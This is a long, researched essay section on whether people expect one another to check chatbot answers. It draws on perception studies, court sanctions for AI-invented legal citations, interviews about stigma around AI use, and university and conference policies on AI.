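### What people assume about each other's use of AI

A norm among ordinary chatbot users depends on what they believe about each other, not about editors. The closest evidence is on what people believe about others' use of AI and opinions of it. Some of it suggests that people overestimate how much others use or approve of AI, and some suggests that they underestimate it.

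#### "Others use it more than I would"

*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes two online studies by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, with 477 adults in the UK and 765 in the US. Participants saw examples of tools that write or alter part of a message, such as writing assistants, software that improves a voice, and video filters that change a facial expression. They rated how likely they were to use such tools and how likely other people were to use them.

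On a scale from 0 to 100, the US participants rated others' likelihood of using the tools at 71 on average and their own at 40. The UK participants, who used a five-point scale, rated others at 3.73 and themselves at 2.80. If the participants resembled the people they were guessing about, the two averages in each country should have matched, so they either overestimated others' likelihood of using the tools or understated their own.

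Participants rated AI use as slightly more acceptable for others than for themselves, so they weren't simply condemning other people. But how acceptable they found a tool was more closely linked to how likely they were to use it than to how likely they thought others were to use it. They seem to have assumed that scruples guide their own behaviour more than other people's. Someone who thinks this way about checking would predict that others skip it, even if she knew that they disapprove of skipping it.

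Purcell's team collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were widely used, so many participants were probably guessing about software they had never tried. The researchers also didn't define "others", so a participant who pictured strangers on the internet may have given a higher number than if she had pictured her sister.

#### No suspicion about the message in hand

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked 647 people in the US to imagine receiving an email in one of four situations, which ranged from personal to professional and from close relationships to strangers. They told one group that the sender had written the email alone, a second that AI had generated it, and a third only that AI might have been involved. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. All participants then gave their impression of the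 sender.

Participants thought less of a sender who they knew had used AI. Zhu and Molnar use this to work out what the other groups believed. Let I_H be the impression of a sender known to have written the message, I_AI the impression of one known to have used AI, and p the chance that a reader gives to AI having written it. An uncertain reader's impression should then be:

I_U = (1 − p) × I_H + p × I_AI

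Solving for p gives p = (I_H − I_U) / (I_H − I_AI). As an invented example, suppose readers give a known human writer 80 points and a known AI user 50. A reader who thinks there is a 46% chance that a writer used AI should give that writer about 66. If she gives 80, she is behaving as if the chance were zero.

Participants who heard nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that a human had written the email. Even those who were told that AI might have been involved formed impressions that Zhu and Molnar call overly positive. Yet 46% of the sample said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

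The 46% figure may overstate how naive the raters were, because it counts people who used AI, not messages written with it. If those people had used AI for a fifth of their messages, the chance that any one message came from AI would be about 9%, and a fair rating in the example would be 77 points instead of 66. That is close to the 80 points for a human writer, so the raters' lack of suspicion may have been partly reasonable.

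The rest may be due to inattention rather than a belief about others. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 study by Molnar and colleagues on how Americans judged risky behaviour in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who read about someone dining indoors, without being told whether that person was vaccinated, judged it no riskier than if they had known the person was. They became much more critical when the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination, still without telling them the person's status.

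Someone who reads a forwarded chatbot answer may never wonder whether the sender checked it. If so, surveys could make people look warier than they are in everyday life, because the question itself prompts the doubt. For example, a person may tell the Reuters Institute that journalists rarely check AI output, but not think about this when reading the news.

#### Whether others like AI

People also underestimate how positively others feel about AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) found this consistently in a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Underestimating others' attitudes made participants less willing to adopt AI themselves, partly because it changed how useful and how risky they expected AI to be.

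This resembles the Oregon landlords' mistake about one another. It matters here because beliefs about other people's approval appear to have changed what participants intended to do, as they would under a social norm. But participants were judging approval of AI, not of checking it. How much someone likes chatbots doesn't have to match how strict they are about checking them, so the result doesn't show which way people would misjudge one another about checking.

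### Why the results can all be true

These studies measured different beliefs at different times:

| What people judged | Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely others are to use AI in messages | Setionago | 2021–22 (data) | Much higher than for themselves |
| The sender of a particular email | Zhu and Molnar | 2025 (paper) | Little or no suspicion of AI use |
| How positive others are about AI | *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* | 2026 (paper) | Lower than the truth |
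| How often journalists check AI output | Reuters Institute | 2025 (data) | A third said always or often, with no true figure to compare |

A woman might believe that most people use AI, that few of them like it much, and that editors are too rushed to check its output. She could still read her cousin's long, unusually well-punctuated birthday message without suspecting that AI helped write it.

The dates matter mostly for beliefs about use, because actual use has grown so quickly. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has followed since 2024, weekly use of AI tools rose from 18% that year to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. A correct estimate from 2024 would have been about half the true figure in 2025 and about a third of it in 2026. People could therefore have overestimated others' use in 2021 and underestimated it since, without changing their estimates.

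The Reuters Institute thinks that people judge others' use of AI quite well. In 2025, 36% said that ordinary people use AI "always" or "often", and 34% used it at least weekly. But the 36% is the share of people who hold a belief about others, not an estimate of how many people use AI, so the two figures could be close by chance. If everyone had known that exactly 34% of people use AI weekly, they might all have answered "sometimes", which would have made the first figure 0%, or all answered "often", which would have made it 100%.

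Beliefs about whether others use and approve of AI may also hide how much checking people do. If people think that others look down on AI, some will keep quiet about using it. A colleague who hides that she asked ChatGPT can't mention that she spent twenty minutes checking its answer. When her co-workers do hear about someone's AI use, it may well be because an error came to light, which would lead them to underestimate how careful other people are.

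### Friends, relatives and colleagues

None of these studies asked people whether their friends, relatives or colleagues check AI answers, or whether these groups think one should. Editors are not the relevant group for the woman with the medicines, and people's estimates of how many others use AI don't show how careful they think those users are. The studies therefore measured neither of the expectations in Bicchieri's definition for a family chat or an office.

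These studies suggest that people, if asked directly, would probably say that others check less than they do. Purcell's participants were reluctant to use certain tools but thought others were more likely to use them, and few people in the Reuters Institute's survey had much faith even in professionals whose job includes checking. But when people get a message from someone they know, they may not wonder whether the sender checked it, just as Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't suspect the email.

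If both guesses are right, the errors would make each other worse. The woman thinks hardly anyone bothers with that sort of thing, so she doesn't read the leaflet. Her father assumes she has read it, so he doesn't read it either.

Researchers could test the first guess cheaply by using existing survey figures. They could ask employees who use AI at work how many out of 100 such employees would admit to having relied on its output without evaluating it, and compare the estimates with the 66% who admitted it in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey. For the second expectation, they could ask chatbot users how many out of 100 other users accept some responsibility for checking, and compare the estimates with F-Secure's figure of about nine in ten. An average estimate of 50 would suggest pluralistic ignorance, though accepting some responsibility is weaker than thinking it wrong not to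 check.

The word "admit" matters in the first question because the true share is probably higher than 66%. If researchers asked how many people had actually skipped a check, an average guess of 80 might look cynical even though it was correct.

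## Penalties for using AI and for failing to check

Suppose the chatbot's answer was wrong, and the woman's father took the two medicines together and fell ill. One of her brothers might be angry that she had asked a chatbot about medicines at all. The other might be angry only that she had passed the answer on without reading the leaflet. Only the second brother would be enforcing a norm of checking.

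Outsiders easily confuse using AI with failing to check. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough but denied that generative AI had written the passage. The court removed the citations, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify what they cite whether or not they use AI. It didn't decide where the two cases had come from, but Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures listed generative AI as the system involved.

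### What courts punish

The best-documented penalties are for lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the airline Avianca argued that Roberto Mata had sued too late over a knee injury. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for helpful cases, and it made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had read the filing for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

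Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz searched for the full text of one, failed to find it and said nothing. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) notes that the record also includes ChatGPT's assurance to him that this case was real. That assurance couldn't verify the case because it came from the same source as the mistake.

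Castel faulted the lawyers for neglecting the "gatekeeping role" that existing rules give them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports a $5,000 penalty for the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to notify their client and every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

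Later courts have said more about how much checking the duty requires. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer improved his drafts with ChatGPT and then used other AI systems to look for errors, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake. Most of the cases were real, so checking only that they existed would have missed most of the problems. According to Vaquill, the court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

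Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, reports that India's Supreme Court applies the duty to check to judges as well as lawyers. The court called citing invented precedents misconduct by the lawyer, declared judgments based on them void, and warned that a judge who relies on one commits a serious lapse.

A lawyer may or may not use AI, and may or may not check. The *Mata* decision covers three of the four combinations, and the remaining one is ordinary careful work:

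| | The lawyer checked | The lawyer did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **The lawyer used AI** | No offence, since Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable tool | Penalty, as for Schwartz |
| **The lawyer did not use AI** | No offence | Penalty, as for LoDuca, who only signed |

LoDuca's position is not unusual. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the court fined a lawyer $3,000 after he drafted motions with his firm's own AI platform. It fined two others $1,000 each for signing the motions without reviewing them. So courts punish lawyers for failing to check, and largely don't mind whether they used AI.

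Their reasons also fit the kind of situation in which Bicchieri expects social norms, because the lawyer saves time by not checking and the harm falls mostly on others. Castel listed the harms of fake cases: the other side wastes time and money exposing them, the court has less time for other work, and the client may lose arguments that real cases would have supported.

### How many cases, and how heavy the penalties

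Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. A barrister's separate list for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier.

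Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that people often do this because they can't get a lawyer. When Vaquill analysed the database in October, about 885 of its 1,492 US decisions involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Among US lawyers, the number of decisions rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The penalties evidently didn't stop the problem from growing, but they may still have made lawyers more careful. Far more lawyers were using AI, and judges and opponents had learned to look for fake cases. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so nobody can say what share of them contained an invented case.

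The worldwide quarterly count may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, so the decline may not mean that lawyers are checking more. A lawyer who checks nothing will cite fewer fake cases if her chatbot invents fewer. Courts also take months to rule on a filing, so the figures lag behind what lawyers are doing.

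The largest US penalty in Charlotin's data as of October came from Joanne Couvrette's lawsuit against her two brothers for control of a family winery in Oregon. Her lawyers filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed fabricated quotations to eight real ones. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that her main lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, then removed the false material and refiled his argument. The judge called this an attempted cover-up and permanently dismissed her $12 million claim.

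The two lawyers had to pay $110,204, of which $15,500 was a fine, calculated at $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation. The other 86% covered the opposing side's legal fees. The lawyers may not have used AI themselves. Couvrette's opponents said she had probably drafted the briefs with it, and her lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary.

Penalties that threaten a lawyer's career have become more common in 2026, though usually something worse than a missed check lies behind them:

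| Court and date | Penalty | What else the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | One lawyer left AI out of her first explanation |
| Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension | One lawyer told the court three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible |
| Federal court in Mississippi, June 2026 | Fines of $2,500 and $3,500, and a two-year bar from the district | Nothing beyond failing to verify, in Vaquill's summary |
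| Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Indefinite suspension | A lawyer was dishonest about four fake cases, and neglected several clients |

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked Arleesha Wilson, the suspended Ohio lawyer, for copies of four cases, she sent him 1,395 pages that didn't include them. At a later hearing she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names, and only then admitted that she had used AI. The four fake cases cost her $7,500, but she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, most of it to a couple whose dispute with a roofer she had mishandled.

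*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) extended the Ninth Circuit's six-month suspension of one lawyer to the US immigration courts. The immigration appeals board rejected the lawyer's argument that a requirement to disclose AI use or verify his filings would be enough, and it published its decision as a precedent. In Canada, a tribunal suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*, says this may be the country's first suspension of a lawyer partly over AI use.

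A lawyer who admits the mistake early can expect to lose a few thousand dollars. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a penalty of less than $2,500 if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The Mississippi case shows that carelessness alone can cost much more. Some judges think the usual fines are too small to deter anyone, and for that reason a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case in 2025 instead of fining them.

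All of this is law, and a lawyer might check her citations only because a court can punish her. But some of the penalties depend on what other people think of the lawyer. The lawyers in *Mata* had to write to their client and the judges, and the Ninth Circuit told its two lawyers to give its order to their clients, their opponents and everyone practising at their firm. Such orders would hardly hurt if colleagues and clients didn't care whether a lawyer reads what she cites.

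### Where nobody is looking for the mistake

Courts find invented cases partly because opposing lawyers have a reason to check every brief. Avianca's lawyers looked up Schwartz's cases because they stood to gain if he was wrong. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. So opponents who find a fake case can win the argument and also be paid for the search. Courts have their own reason to care, too. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes Oregon's chief justice, who said that dealing with fabricated arguments takes time away from other cases.

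Journalists also have readers who may notice a mistake, especially the people they quote. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job in 2026 after his story about a rogue AI agent included quotes that an AI system had invented. A remark that The New York Times attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was really an AI-generated summary of his views, according to the newspaper's correction, which Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduces on his blog.

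It's hard to tell whether Edwards lost his job for using AI to handle quotes at all, or only for failing to check them against what the person had said. If he had checked, there would have been no false quotes, and perhaps nobody would have asked whether he used AI.

In many other jobs, errors go unnoticed. Axios also describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers don't validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. The family chat is more like these jobs than a courtroom, because the father and brothers aren't hoping to find mistakes in what the woman says and probably won't look anything up.

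### What it costs to be seen using AI

Informal disapproval of using AI is easier to find than informal disapproval of failing to check its answers. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024 about how AI had affected their dealings with one another. Seven students, unprompted, brought up shame or stigma about using AI.

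Some feared others would think them lazy, stupid or foolish. One student described a seminar in which the teacher allowed ChatGPT, but about half the class was afraid to use it. She said they would use it at home because "no one's watching them, no one cares". Another said people definitely use it but don't talk about it. A third minded being seen using it by strangers more than by friends, who would understand.

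The students seemed to worry that others would think they couldn't do the work themselves. None of the words they feared is about accuracy, though "lazy" comes closest, since a lazy person might skip the check. Despite their shame, 13 of the 17 said that help between students now often came through AI. One would put a classmate's question to ChatGPT and send back the answer. The classmate would thank her warmly, but she felt that she had done nothing.

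Seventeen students are too few to show how common shame is, and the findings may be out of date because AI use has spread so fast in the past two years. Disapproval also varies within a single profession. Hicks notes that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now ban AI for most coursework, but 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said in 2026 that they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

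Older people have similar worries. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. They also asked whether people would tell others they had used AI. Sixty-four people described at least one task. They were mostly heavy AI users found through the researchers' own networks, and many were well-educated and in mid or late career.

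One said she would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools. Others would tell colleagues but not clients, or would mention AI only if they could explain how little it had done. They were afraid people would think they hadn't done any work. One person said, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

If even enthusiasts feel this way, people who use AI less may feel it more strongly, though they may also have less to hide. The fear also depends on the audience. One lecturer was reluctant to tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they were too fond of AI to listen to criticism of it.

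Experiments suggest that people have reason to fear disapproval for using AI. In Zhu and Molnar's study, readers thought less of a sender they knew had used AI to write an email. Wei and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, and Kadoma and colleagues (2025) on how disclosure affects later evaluations and hiring. They also connect their own participants' fear of losing credit with research by Reif and colleagues (2025).

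#### A crowd can be cruder than its members

Disapproval can also be public and organised. In early 2026, the developers of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, released Attie, an AI tool that helps people design their own feeds. Its account soon became the second most blocked on the network. News reports attributed this to an "anti-AI" user base.

Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, found that people's views were more complicated than that. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 20 people who used Bluesky or Mastodon, a network of independent servers that each set their own rules. On both networks, users, developers and moderators share decisions that a company would otherwise make, so they have to argue about what AI may do there.

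The researchers described seven uses of AI, including turning bullet points into a post, correcting its grammar, adding an image, summarising a feed and choosing what appears in it. People accepted some uses and rejected others, and hardly any of their arguments were simply for or against AI. Their reasons concerned the technology itself, how someone had introduced it, and what people would do with it. The same person could weigh these reasons differently for different uses.

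Blocking an account doesn't show whether someone would accept AI for grammar but not for choosing posts, or wants no AI at all. If people on Bluesky mostly see the blocks and the angry posts, they may overestimate how hostile others are, much as the Oregon landlords misjudged one another. Twenty interviews are too few to show that this happened, but they do show why counting blocks or dislikes is a poor way to find out whether people would forgive AI use by someone who had checked the result.

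### Do people mind the use or the carelessness?

So far, the evidence suggests that people informally disapprove of using AI more than of failing to check it. But people who learn that someone used AI may also assume that she didn't check its answers. Wei and colleagues report a fear that some communities would assume "delegation rather than oversight". If so, people who seem to be punishing someone for using AI may really be punishing her for not checking, which they assume but can't see.

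Suppose an observer takes u points off her opinion of someone for using AI, and another k points for not checking. Let q be the chance she gives that a known AI user didn't check. If she can't see whether there was a check, a known user loses:

u + q × k

Suppose u is 10, k is 30 and q is 70%, so the user loses 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31 points. This observer minds failing to check three times as much as using AI, but in an experiment where she learned only whether someone had used AI, the measured penalty for use would be 31 points. The result would be the same if u were 31 and k were 0, in which case she wouldn't care about checking at all.

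Researchers can separate the two by varying them independently. They could show everyone the same accurate memo and describe its writer in one of four ways. With the first set of numbers, the results would be:

| | The writer checked the facts | The writer did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Used AI** | −10 | −40 |
| **Did not use AI** | 0 | −30 |

Comparing the careful AI user with the careless writer who didn't use AI shows whether people mind AI use or carelessness more. In this example, people think less of the careless writer, so they mind carelessness more. The memo has to be accurate in all four versions, because people may judge a missed check more harshly once it has caused a mistake. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with an inaccurate memo to see how much more harshly people judge.

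Zhu and Molnar varied only whether the sender had used AI, so their result can't show which of the two explanations is right. The interviews can't either. The students and professionals expressed shame about using AI and admitting to it, but those were the topics they were discussing. They might have expressed just as much embarrassment if asked about a time when they had passed on a wrong answer.

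Carelessness may matter less informally than it does in court because it is harder to notice than AI use. A relative can quickly recognize AI use from a chatbot's typical phrasing in a message, but to notice a missed check, he would have to do the check himself and find a mistake. AI use may therefore attract more disapproval in practice, even if everyone minds carelessness more.

### What happens when people hide their use

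The observer in the example deducts 31 points for known AI use, but only 10 if the user can prove she checked the answer, and none if the use stays hidden. Someone who wants the observer's good opinion is therefore better off hiding the AI use than checking the answer and admitting that they used AI.

That applies to both careful and careless people, so the observer can't tell from silence which kind a person is. She can't reward those who check, and she learns nothing that would improve her estimate of q. If she hears about AI use only when it goes wrong, she may even increase her estimate to 90%, which would raise the penalty for known use to 37 points and make people hide their use more.

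Lawyers' denials show how strong the wish to hide AI use can be. Using AI isn't an offence in court, yet the lawyer before the Ninth Circuit denied it three times, and others have denied it until a judge pressed them. They may have thought that using AI would itself count against them. More likely, they saw that if they admitted it, they would be asked whether anyone had read the cases. The Ninth Circuit said that denying AI use gains a lawyer nothing. That is true once someone has noticed a fake case, but a lawyer whose fake cases go unnoticed is never asked about AI.

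### Whether disapproval makes people more careful

Disapproval of AI use might still do some good. Someone who is ashamed of using AI has an extra reason to avoid mistakes, because a mistake could reveal that she used it.

The cost-benefit formula shows how this could work. An employee asks a chatbot to summarise a report for her manager. The summary has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cause her $20 worth of trouble, and a check that catches 90% of errors would take $1.50 worth of her time. The expected saving from checking is 0.05 × $20 × 0.9 = $0.90, so she doesn't check. If a mistake would also reveal that she had used AI, and she would pay $30 to avoid that embarrassment, the expected saving rises to 0.05 × $50 × 0.9 = $2.25, so she checks.

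But the summary's style can also reveal that she used AI. People in Wei and colleagues' survey complained that AI emails sounded bland or artificial, and a manager is more likely to notice that than a wrong figure. An employee who wants to hide her use of AI and has ten minutes to spare may spend them making the summary sound like her. The wrong figure would still be there, and the manager would have less reason to doubt it.

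Disapproval can also lead people to use AI where nobody can help them. The students in the seminar had permission to use ChatGPT in front of a teacher who might have spotted a wrong answer, but many preferred to use it at home.

A $30 penalty for passing on a wrong summary without checking it would give the employee the same reason to check and no reason to hide her use of AI. Her manager wouldn't need to know how she had written it. The Nebraska court took action over two cases that didn't exist without ever finding out whether AI had invented them.

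## How expectations about chatbots spread and settle

The woman who forwarded the answer about her father's medicines probably had some idea of what her family expected of her. Families rarely write down rules about chatbots, so she would have picked it up from what her relatives did and said. Most research on how such expectations spread is about whether to use AI, not whether to check its answers. Expectations about checking may spread differently, because checking is harder to see than use.

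### Copying other people

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who isn't sure how to write a market analysis. The employee walks around the office and sees that the others usually ask an AI tool for help or, in other versions, usually ask a senior analyst. The employee then does one or the other, and the client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

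| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The employee asked AI** | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| **The employee asked the analyst** | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Participants reported more regret about asking AI than about asking the analyst, whatever the others did. But knowing that the others used AI lowered that regret by about 0.4 points, while regret about asking the analyst hardly changed. So in this story, seeing others use AI made it easier to use AI without making it harder to ask a human. Whether the employee had watched colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.

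Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that people imitate others partly to avoid regret. The experiment supports only part of this, because participants never chose anything. They were given a story that described what they had done and always ended badly, and they said how they would feel afterwards. Given a choice, they might have acted differently if they had expected the report to go well.

The paper also cites Alexander and colleagues (2018), who found that people were more likely to adopt an algorithm after seeing others use it than after learning how accurate it was. If the same is true of chatbots, their use could spread through an office before anyone there knows how often the answers are right.

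Regret could also encourage checking, since it is part of the loss from acting on a wrong answer in the cost-benefit formula. Someone who skips a check that all her colleagues make would probably regret a mistake more than someone whose colleagues never check. That would make checking more worthwhile where it is already common, but nobody seems to have tested this.

To learn from her colleagues to check a chatbot's answers, a newcomer would have to notice them checking. She can see a colleague type a question into ChatGPT, but if the colleague then opens a report to compare the figures, that looks like ordinary reading. A newcomer who copies what she sees may therefore use the chatbot without checking its answers.

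### When a chatbot's answer describes what others do

People can also learn what others do from the chatbot itself, if its designers include such claims in its answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested this approach with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women connect households with the public health system, often with limited training and little supervision.

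The researchers showed them pictures of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot gave the same advice in four ways. The chatbot either stated the advice plainly, said that most health workers in the area followed it (for example, "84%"), told a story about a fellow worker who had followed it, or attributed it to the health department's guidelines. Each woman saw four answers, two to routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two about harder situations, such as a family that resists a hospital birth. About half of the answers were wrong. She said whether she would follow each one.

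In separate comparisons, the women also chose which versions they preferred. The table combines the routine and harder questions:

| How the chatbot presented the advice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 22 | 84% | 55% |
| As what most local workers do | 36 | 79% | 69% |
| As a fellow worker's story | 53 | 86% | 94% |
| As health department guidelines | 11 | 90% | 8% |

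The women liked the stories best and followed almost all the wrong advice in them. They liked the official version least but were best at telling right advice from wrong when they used it. When the advice was presented as what most local workers do, they followed 57% of the wrong answers to routine questions and 80% of the wrong answers about harder situations. They seem to have relied more on other workers when they were less sure themselves.

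Interviews suggested a reason for the difference. One woman had never heard of the vaccine rule the chatbot gave her, but she thought it might be a new update because a fellow worker had supposedly given the same advice. Another said of a wrong answer, "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared", meaning that she compared it with what she already knew. If that knowledge counts as independent of the answer, she was checking it, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to showing how social cues affect checking.

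The official errors may also have been easier to catch. The women had trained on the department's guidelines, so they could recognise a false statement about them. Their training couldn't help them rule out a story about a colleague who stopped trying to persuade a reluctant family, because that might really have happened. The difference between 94% and 8% may therefore owe more to how easily the women could test the claim than to the official tone. The numbers are also small, with 36 wrong answers in the story version and 25 in the official one, and no patient's health depended on what the women said.

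Wadhwa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 trials in which messages about norms, delivered by text, poster or print, had almost no effect on average. They think such messages may work better from a chatbot because it holds a conversation. Their own experiment can't confirm this because the women in it saw only a picture of a single reply and never talked to the chatbot.

The messages said that other workers follow the chatbot's advice, not that they check it, and this seems to have made the women less careful. A woman who reads "most people take these two medicines together" may likewise feel less need to open the leaflet.

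### What colleagues don't tell one another

People who can't see each other checking AI answers could still talk about it. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used AI at work at least once a week, including lawyers, accountants, software engineers and marketers. The interviews took place between December 2024 and January 2025.

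Where colleagues did talk, they learned from each other. One software engineer learned in a team meeting that Microsoft's Copilot could write tests for his code, which hadn't occurred to him. An accountant said she sometimes confirms an AI answer with a senior person or a colleague. Looking up the rule alone would protect her just as well against a mistake, but then nobody else would learn that she checks.

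Many of the others kept quiet about using AI. A trainee solicitor thought that older colleagues looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to it while her employer's policy was still a draft. Some also took pride in removing signs of AI from their work, because they saw this as proof of their expertise.

One man used AI to fix a colleague's Excel formula and never told her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. She didn't learn that AI could solve such problems, and she had no reason to ask whether he had tested the result. Next time, she may ask him again, or try a chatbot without knowing that its formulas need testing.

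When one data analyst began using ChatGPT for formulas, she was sure the answers were right because they came so quickly, but some of them didn't work. She now knows enough to question them. Her colleagues care only about the result, not how she got it, so a beginner in her office would probably have to learn by making the same mistakes.

Some of this silence has causes other than shame. A professor said she wouldn't talk about AI for the same reason she wouldn't talk about Excel, and a software engineer said nobody cared how he got the job done. Both might stay silent even if their employers removed the stigma around using AI.

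One bid writer came closest to enforcing a norm among colleagues, by teasing them about answers they had obviously pasted from ChatGPT ("guys, you've just popped this into AI, haven't you?"). She objected both to writing that missed the point of the question and to people passing off AI text as their own.

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 regular users almost two years ago, when fewer people used AI at work, so they can't say how common any of this is. But the interviews do show how an office could be full of people who have learned to check AI answers and still have no shared expectation that anyone does.

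### Written rules

Organisations can also write down their expectations, but if they do it badly, people make up their own. For *The New Calculator?*, Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 students and 11 teachers at two UK universities, starting in December 2023. Official guidance was unclear and teachers' messages were inconsistent, so students followed unspoken rules about when AI use was appropriate and how far to rely on it.

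US universities have since written many documents on student AI use. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 694 of them from 101 highly ranked universities and identifies nine recurring rules. One rule, which appears in documents from 98 of the universities, makes students accountable for any inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content they submit. One version says that each student must assess whether the AI's output is valid. So nearly all these universities have told at least some students in writing that they are responsible for checking AI output.

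Students may not know the rule exists, though, since the typical university had six documents from four different offices. Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule can't be a social norm among people who don't know about it.

#### How the wording affects people

Mehreen and colleagues then showed the nine rules to 20 students and 20 teachers and asked each of them to discuss three or four. They were especially interested in two overlapping rules, one that says passing off AI-generated content as your own is academic dishonesty and the one that makes students accountable for errors.

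The dishonesty rule made some students want to hide their AI use. One said, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself", and expected teachers to think that students who admitted using AI were lazy. Students mostly accepted the accountability rule. Five said they habitually checked AI output, and one of them explained that "you're the one submitting it at the end of the day". A teacher who already used the rule said he graded whatever students handed in, whether or not an error came from AI.

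The interviews can't establish the researchers' conclusion that wording changes what students do, because every student saw both rules and nobody compared a class taught under one with a class taught under the other. The five students who check may have done so before they read any rule. The interviewers also didn't ask students whether they thought their classmates check, so the study shows that students accept a duty to check, but not that they expect one another to do it.

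Students also watch each other. One had seen classmates ignore a ban on AI, get away with it and even earn better grades, and didn't think students would follow a complete ban. People may be much less likely to follow a rule when they can see others breaking it.

#### When people copy the words of a rule

Computer science has a similar gap between what people expect and what they do. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading conferences have policies on disclosing AI use in papers. They also asked 109 researchers what a disclosure should contain. Of these, 71% wanted authors to state that they take responsibility for the work, and 62% wanted to know how humans had overseen the AI.

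The researchers then used an AI model to read 13,867 actual disclosures from two conferences. A statement of responsibility appeared in only 23% of the disclosures at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 2% of those at EMNLP, a language processing conference.

Authors may not have known that readers wanted a disclosure. The main professional societies' policies don't specify what details it should include. The 109 researchers volunteered for the survey, so they may care more about disclosure than most authors do. But if the 71% is roughly right, most researchers expected a disclosure that few authors provided.

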